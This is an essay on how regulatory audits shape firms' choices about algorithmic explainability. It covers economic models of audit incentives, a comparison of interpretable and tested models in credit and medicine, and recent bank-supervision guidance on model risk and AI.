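Outside evaluators can examine only the systems that companies choose to build. A bank that expects an audit may choose a scoring model its own staff understand, so they can find and fix faults before the supervisor does. Or it may choose one too complicated for the supervisor to follow. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) uses a simple economic model to work out when a company will do each.

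### What a company gains and loses from explainability

In their model, a firm uses an algorithm that may break the rules, perhaps without the firm's knowledge. The firm chooses x and p to minimise its expected cost:

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) m η(x) F

- x is how explainable the system is, on a scale from 0 to 1. C(x) is the cost of moving away from the level the firm would choose without regulation, including lost accuracy and engineers' time.
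- p is the probability that the system complies with the rules. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of achieving this, for example through internal audits. It rises with p and falls with x, because staff find faults more easily in a system they understand.
- m is the probability that the regulator audits the firm.
- η(x) is the probability that an audit detects a violation if there is one.
- F is the fine.

The last part of the formula is the expected fine. The firm pays only if its system breaks the rules, the regulator audits it and the audit detects the violation.

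The firm's best choice of x satisfies

C′(x) = −Ψₓ − η′(x)(1 − p)mF

The left side is the cost of making the system slightly more explainable. On the right, −Ψₓ is what the firm saves on compliance, and the rest is the increase in its expected fine because audits detect more. If explainability doesn't affect detection, η′(x) is zero and only the saving remains. In that case audits always encourage explainability, because the threat of a fine makes the firm want to comply and explainability makes compliance cheaper. If explainability greatly improves detection, the extra fines can outweigh the saving, and the firm then makes its system less explainable than it would have been without audits.

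Suppose a bank's credit model has a 20% chance of violating the rules, the supervisor audits half of all banks, and the fine is €10 million. If the model is opaque and an audit detects only 20% of violations, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × €10 million, or €0.2 million. If an explainable model raises detection to 80%, the expected fine rises to €0.8 million. The bank gains from explainability only if it reduces compliance costs by more than €0.6 million plus the cost of making the model explainable.

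This calculation assumes that explainability doesn't change the bank's chance of complying. A bank that understands its model better could also comply more often, and at 95% compliance its expected fine would fall back to €0.2 million. If the supervisor could detect 80% of violations in either model, opacity would not protect the bank, and the bank would gain from explainability whenever it saved more on compliance than it cost.

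Better detection benefits society because it prevents harm. Lambin and Raizonville show that when explainability helps auditors, firms choose less of it than would be best for everyone, as long as they don't comply more than they should.

The result depends heavily on how well auditors cope with opaque systems. In an illustrative version of the model, with a harm of 1 and a fine of 4, audits encourage explainability only if the detection rate rises by less than η₀³ per unit of explainability, where η₀ is the detection rate at the starting level of explainability. This limit is 0.008 for η₀ = 0.2 and 0.125 for η₀ = 0.5. If auditors can't detect anything at the starting level, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

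Auditors' methods can therefore influence the outcome. The consumer group tested the bank's model without needing to understand it, by changing only the postcode in its invented loan applications. Banks have little reason to use complexity to avoid scrutiny if a supervisor tests behaviour this way, but more if it relies mainly on reading their explanations.

### When disclosure backfires

So far, the regulator does not know how explainable a system is before auditing it, so it audits all firms equally often. A law could require firms to disclose how explainable their systems are before any audit. The regulator might then audit explainable systems less, because firms that understand their systems are more likely to comply. It might instead audit them more, because those audits are more likely to succeed, which Lambin and Raizonville call "regulatory opportunism".

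If the supervisor in the example cut the audit rate for explainable models from 50% to 20%, the bank's expected fine would fall from €0.8 million to €0.32 million. If it raised the rate to 70%, the expected fine would rise to €1.12 million. When explainability does not affect detection, disclosure always encourages explainability. Disclosure is most likely to discourage it when the fine is small and explainability greatly helps auditors but barely lowers the cost of compliance.

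Lambin and Raizonville consider several remedies. Lawmakers could set a minimum standard of explainability, though somebody would first have to define and measure it. They could also instruct the regulator to ignore ease of detection when it decides whom to audit. If neither is possible, it may be better not to disclose explainability. Making firms prove their innocence would strongly encourage them to build systems they can explain. The EU's Product Liability Directive partly does this by letting a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard for a claimant to prove one.

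They also suggest that governments consider having no audits where audits would lead firms to hide violations. This advice is harder to accept because, in the basic model, a firm that faces no audits has no reason to pay for compliance. Ending audits could preserve explainability but allow more violations, unless customers or courts punished the firm.

Lambin and Raizonville published a revised version, *From Black Box to Glass Box*, in *Information Economics and Policy* in December 2025. In the abstract, they keep the main result and warn that audits may encourage the spread of black-box algorithms, but they no longer mention minimum standards or doing without audits.

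### Which explanation a regulator should demand

A regulator that can require an explanation still has to decide what the explanation should cover. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a lender that wants accurate predictions from a credit model and a regulator that also wants similar approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants. The regulator can't take in the whole model, so it sees only a linear formula that approximates the credit score with a few variables.

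It can choose between three policies:

1. allow only models that are simple enough to understand completely
2. allow complex models, but restrict them using a general explanation, built from the variables that best summarise the score on average
3. allow complex models, but restrict them using a targeted explanation, built from the variables most closely related to the difference between the groups

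Suppose the postcode accounts for only 2% of the variation in a bank's scores but most of the difference between groups. A general explanation with five variables would probably include income and missed payments and leave out the postcode. The bank could then satisfy any limit on the listed variables and keep using the postcode as before. A targeted explanation would include the postcode, so the regulator could limit its effect.

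Blattner and colleagues tested these policies on data from a large credit bureau. They trained a boosted-tree model on more than 200,000 borrowers, with over 500 features for each. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They then compared the results on borrowers left out of the training data.

| Policy | How much more likely the lender was to approve non-minority applicants |
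|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple model only | 3.5 points |
| Complex model with a general explanation | 0.9 points |
| Complex model with a targeted explanation | close to zero |

With 10,000 applicants in each group, the unrestricted model would approve 450 more people from the non-minority group. Requiring a simple model would reduce this difference by only 100, and the simple model predicted defaults considerably worse. The complex models remained good predictors under either restriction, so both the lender and the regulator did better with them than with the simple one.

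In a second test, the regulator wanted a score that would still work in a bad economy. The targeted explanation used variables whose link to repayment changes with economic conditions. Complex models restricted this way again did better than a simple one.

The theory does favour simple models in some cases. If the regulator's ideal model is easy to describe but the conflict with the lender is not, a simplified explanation will miss much of the conflict. A fully transparent model may then be worth the loss of accuracy.

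### What both models take for granted

Both models assume that the company tells the truth about its system. A company that manipulates its explanations could appear explainable to Lambin and Raizonville's regulator, or show Blattner's regulator a harmless formula, while its real system broke the rules. Both models also assume that the company and the regulator calculate their interests correctly and that the regulator can enforce its decisions.

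Lambin and Raizonville measure explainability with a single number, so in their model anything that helps the firm understand its system can also help the auditor. In practice, a bank might build excellent diagnostic tools and keep them to itself. Compliance would then be cheaper for the bank, but the supervisor would be no better at detecting violations unless it could demand the tools or their results. The model also assumes that audits never find an innocent firm guilty and that they happen before the system is used on a large scale. Lambin and Raizonville did not test it on real firms.

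Blattner and colleagues used data on real borrowers, but no regulator imposed these policies on a real lender. They also assumed that the regulator knows exactly where its aims differ from the lender's. A supervisor needs data on each borrower's ethnicity to target differences between ethnic groups. US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race when people apply for consumer loans other than mortgages, so a supervisor there might have to estimate it from names and addresses. Errors in these estimates could lead the supervisor to target the wrong variables.

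The two papers can be reconciled. In the first, firms can choose opacity because nothing requires them to provide a useful explanation. In the second, the targeted explanation works much like a minimum standard, because a lender cannot use its model unless it can provide one. This standard requires only information about a particular concern, which is easier to define than explainability in general.

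### Testing instead of explanation

Some researchers think regulators should care less about explanations and more about whether a system works. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. Trials showed that such drugs work, while plausible theories have often led doctors to useless or harmful treatments. London argued that regulators should require evidence that a medical AI system is accurate and reliable for a particular task, and limit its use to that task.

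Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors judge individual decisions. A program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays may produce a heat map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affected its answer. A highlighted part of a lung may include both a possible infection and the edge of the heart, and the map does not show which of the two mattered. A doctor may assume it was the infection, because people tend to guess that the program used the feature they would have used.

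They preferred thorough validation, including external validation, which tests a system on data from places other than where it was developed. Wong and colleagues published such a test in 2021, using records from a Michigan hospital system to examine a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Wong's team did not need to know how the program calculated its predictions to find this.

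A test can also miss a dangerous mistake if the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described models trained on hospital records that predicted pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home might have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk. The model would have scored well on more records from the same hospitals, but a doctor who could read its rule about asthma would have noticed the problem.

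Lending has a further difficulty because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, whereas a hospital usually finds out whether a patient had pneumonia. If a model underrates some applicants, the repayment data will contain few of the loans that would show the error.

The bank could get this evidence by lending to some people it would normally refuse based on its model. Suppose it approves 500 random applicants with a predicted default risk of 9%, just above its limit. If the prediction is right, about 45 of them will default. If only 20 do, the model greatly overestimates this group's risk. But the bank may have to wait years to find out, and few banks would run the same experiment with applicants whose predicted risk is 40%.

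Test results can replace an explanation as evidence that a system works in general, but not as a way for someone to contest a particular decision. An applicant refused by a bank may learn that its model is 92% accurate and still not know whether her file contains an error. The EU right to an explanation and the American duty to give reasons both apply however well the model performs.

### Models that are interpretable from the start

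The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use models that people can understand without a separate explanation, instead of choosing between testing a black box and explaining it. A post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

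One of Rudin's examples concerns COMPAS, the program that judges in Wisconsin may consult about the risk of reoffending. COMPAS can use more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues found that a short set of rules was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years if a defendant meets any of these conditions:

- he is male and 18 to 20 years old
- the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
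- the defendant has more than three prior offences

Anyone who reads these rules can see that they count being young and male against a defendant, and can object. A readable model can still be unfair, but the unfairness is harder to hide. A judge can also check the result by hand, which helps catch typing errors in the data.

Rudin thinks that interpretable models can often be as accurate as black-box models, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Many models usually predict about equally well on such data, so at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-score company FICO, her team submitted an interpretable credit model that was about as accurate as the black-box models they compared it with.

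The simple model that Blattner and colleagues tested predicted much worse than the complex ones, which seems to contradict this finding, but it was a linear regression with a few variables. Rudin's team had more flexible models that could, for example, let risk fall steeply over the first two years in a job and then level off. Blattner's results are good evidence against requiring very simple formulas for credit scoring, but much weaker evidence against requiring the best interpretable model a bank can build.

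The cost of such a requirement depends on how strictly the law defines "explainable". In the *Research Spotlight* from Wharton's Mack Institute, Walter Zhang describes calculating what companies lose if the law limits them to rules as short as one sentence, such as a 10% discount for everyone in Philadelphia. A ban on complex models would cost companies less if it still allowed a table of 20 factors.

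Rudin suggested that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version of this rule would require companies that sell a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This would help regulators considerably, because a bank that built a complex model, for example, would have to show what the complexity adds. But the bank could make its own model look better by putting little effort into the alternative, so the regulator might need someone else to build it.

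None of this offers an easy solution for language models. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables with a modest number of columns, and no set of short rules is enough to converse with a customer or read a contract.

### How bank supervisors choose between them

Banks have used statistical models for decades, so their supervisors have more experience with this choice than most regulators. In 2020, the ACPR, a French supervisor, proposed four levels of explanation, depending on the audience and the risk. Télécom Paris' *The ACPR's guidelines on explainability* (2020) lists them as observation, justification, approximation and replication. Customers would usually get only the first level. Auditors would typically need the fourth, which even a neural network could meet, because auditors must be able to reproduce the model's behaviour but not necessarily understand its inner workings.

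The ACPR also suggested that supervisors test banks with "challenger models". A supervisor could train its own model on a bank's data and examine the applicants on whom the two models disagree. Astrid Bertrand, who wrote the Télécom Paris article, doubted that supervisors could do this for the many AI systems that banks use. She also thought the ACPR had underestimated what customers need. The Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet supports her on this point.

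In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on how to examine credit-scoring models.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lets banks combine explanation and testing. A bank can judge whether a model's design is sound by examining the theory behind it or, where this is impractical, by using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. The guidance also describes outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened. Objective reviewers, who may be the bank's own staff, should check this work and have enough expertise, independence and influence to get the model changed.

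The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. In Lambin and Raizonville's terms, a bank is fined only for harm or violations that a supervisor can trace to its model, not for the model's opacity.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because the agencies considered both too new and fast-changing. If a bank uses boosted trees to score applicants and a language model to summarise their files for loan officers, the guidance covers only the scoring model, even though a bad summary could lead an officer to refuse someone. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, said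 in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

Bank examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June. In September, a group representing state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

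In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that mainly covers generative and agentic systems. It uses the term "super intelligence" for what the OCC's earlier documents called artificial intelligence, following a September executive order. The framework bases risk more on the consequences of failure and how much authority a system has than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

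Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes explainability as one of several risk factors in the OCC's framework, along with whether anyone can reverse a decision and how much the system does without human approval. The law firm notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Still, a bank that knows what examiners will ask has a reason to prepare answers.

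Canada's approach covers more institutions and more kinds of AI. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated banks and insurers. Each institution must decide how explainable a model needs to be, based on its purpose, its autonomy, the law and its possible effect on customers. For black-box models, the institution should consider alternative controls. Someone independent of the developers should check whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. The guideline also lists excessive overrides as a possible reason to retire a model. Institutions should keep retired models for a time as a fallback.

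In a letter published with *Guideline E-23*, OSFI responded to some institutions that had asked what to do about suppliers that sell black-box models or refuse to share documentation. OSFI made no exception for such cases. It also applies the same principles to generative AI as to older models. A Canadian bank that rents a language model will therefore need to get enough information from the supplier, find other ways to check the model or limit how it uses the model. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to make their models easier to examine, at least if enough banks are prepared to switch suppliers.

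Supervisors in other countries face the same choice. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) discusses how regulators could handle models that nobody can fully explain. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper, but the views are the authors' own. According to a summary by the Swiss legal centre CDBF, strictly applying existing rules would in effect prohibit the most advanced AI models and could deprive banks of better ways to manage risk. The paper proposes matching the required explainability to the importance of the use and the complexity of the model, so an internal chatbot would need less than a system that makes decisions about customers.

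The paper also suggests ways to limit the damage from a model that supervisors can't explain. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and some use their own models to calculate how much. According to a summary on the website NoCash, regulators could restrict complex models to certain types of risk or apply output floors, which set a minimum for the result. If a standard formula requires €100 million of capital and the floor is 72.5%, the level in the international Basel III rules, the bank must hold at least €72.5 million, even if its own model calculates that €50 million is enough.

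A floor like this protects depositors from a model that underestimates risk, whether or not anyone understands why. It would not help the woman whose loan the bank refused, because no minimum score or approval rate can show whether the bank treated her fairly.

### Courts that defer to audited AI

Government agencies also use AI to make decisions. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. When someone challenges an agency's decision, a court normally looks at the agency's records and the reasons it gave. That review becomes difficult if an important part of the reasoning took place inside a model that neither the judge nor the agency's staff can explain.

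Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that courts concentrate on how well the agency audited its AI. The proposal has three parts:

- Each AI system would have a dossier that records its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions.
- The agency would have to follow a new legal procedure when a change to the model amounts to a change in the rule it applies.
- Under "deference to audit", a court would check whether the agency had audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. An agency that had done so would get more deference than one that merely claimed to be expert.

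Suppose an agency uses a model to help decide 50,000 disability claims. A court could examine one audit of the model, confirm from the dossier that the agency used the audited version, and rely on the same audit in later cases. Caputo expects this to reduce the work of oversight, which would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

The proposal would also change the incentive that worries Lambin and Raizonville. In their model, a system that is easy to audit exposes the firm to more fines. Under deference to audit, an agency with such a system would be more likely to win in court. Agencies would still have a reason to hide serious faults, but an agency with a good system would want to prove that it is good.

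An audit describes the whole system, but a claimant wants the right decision in her own case. If the model is 97% accurate, it will get 1,500 of the 50,000 claims wrong. A judge who defers too readily to the audit might dismiss the complaints of all 1,500 people. A court could avoid this by accepting the audit as evidence that the system is generally sound, while still requiring the agency to answer specific objections, such as that a medical report was missing.

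Courts would also need to scrutinize the audits. An agency that audits its own system, or chooses a friendly auditor, raises the same independence problem as an AI company that invites its evaluators. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted judges' discretion as a safeguard without evidence that it worked, and a court could just as easily accept a weak audit. Judges without technical training may need their own experts to tell a careful audit from a superficial one.
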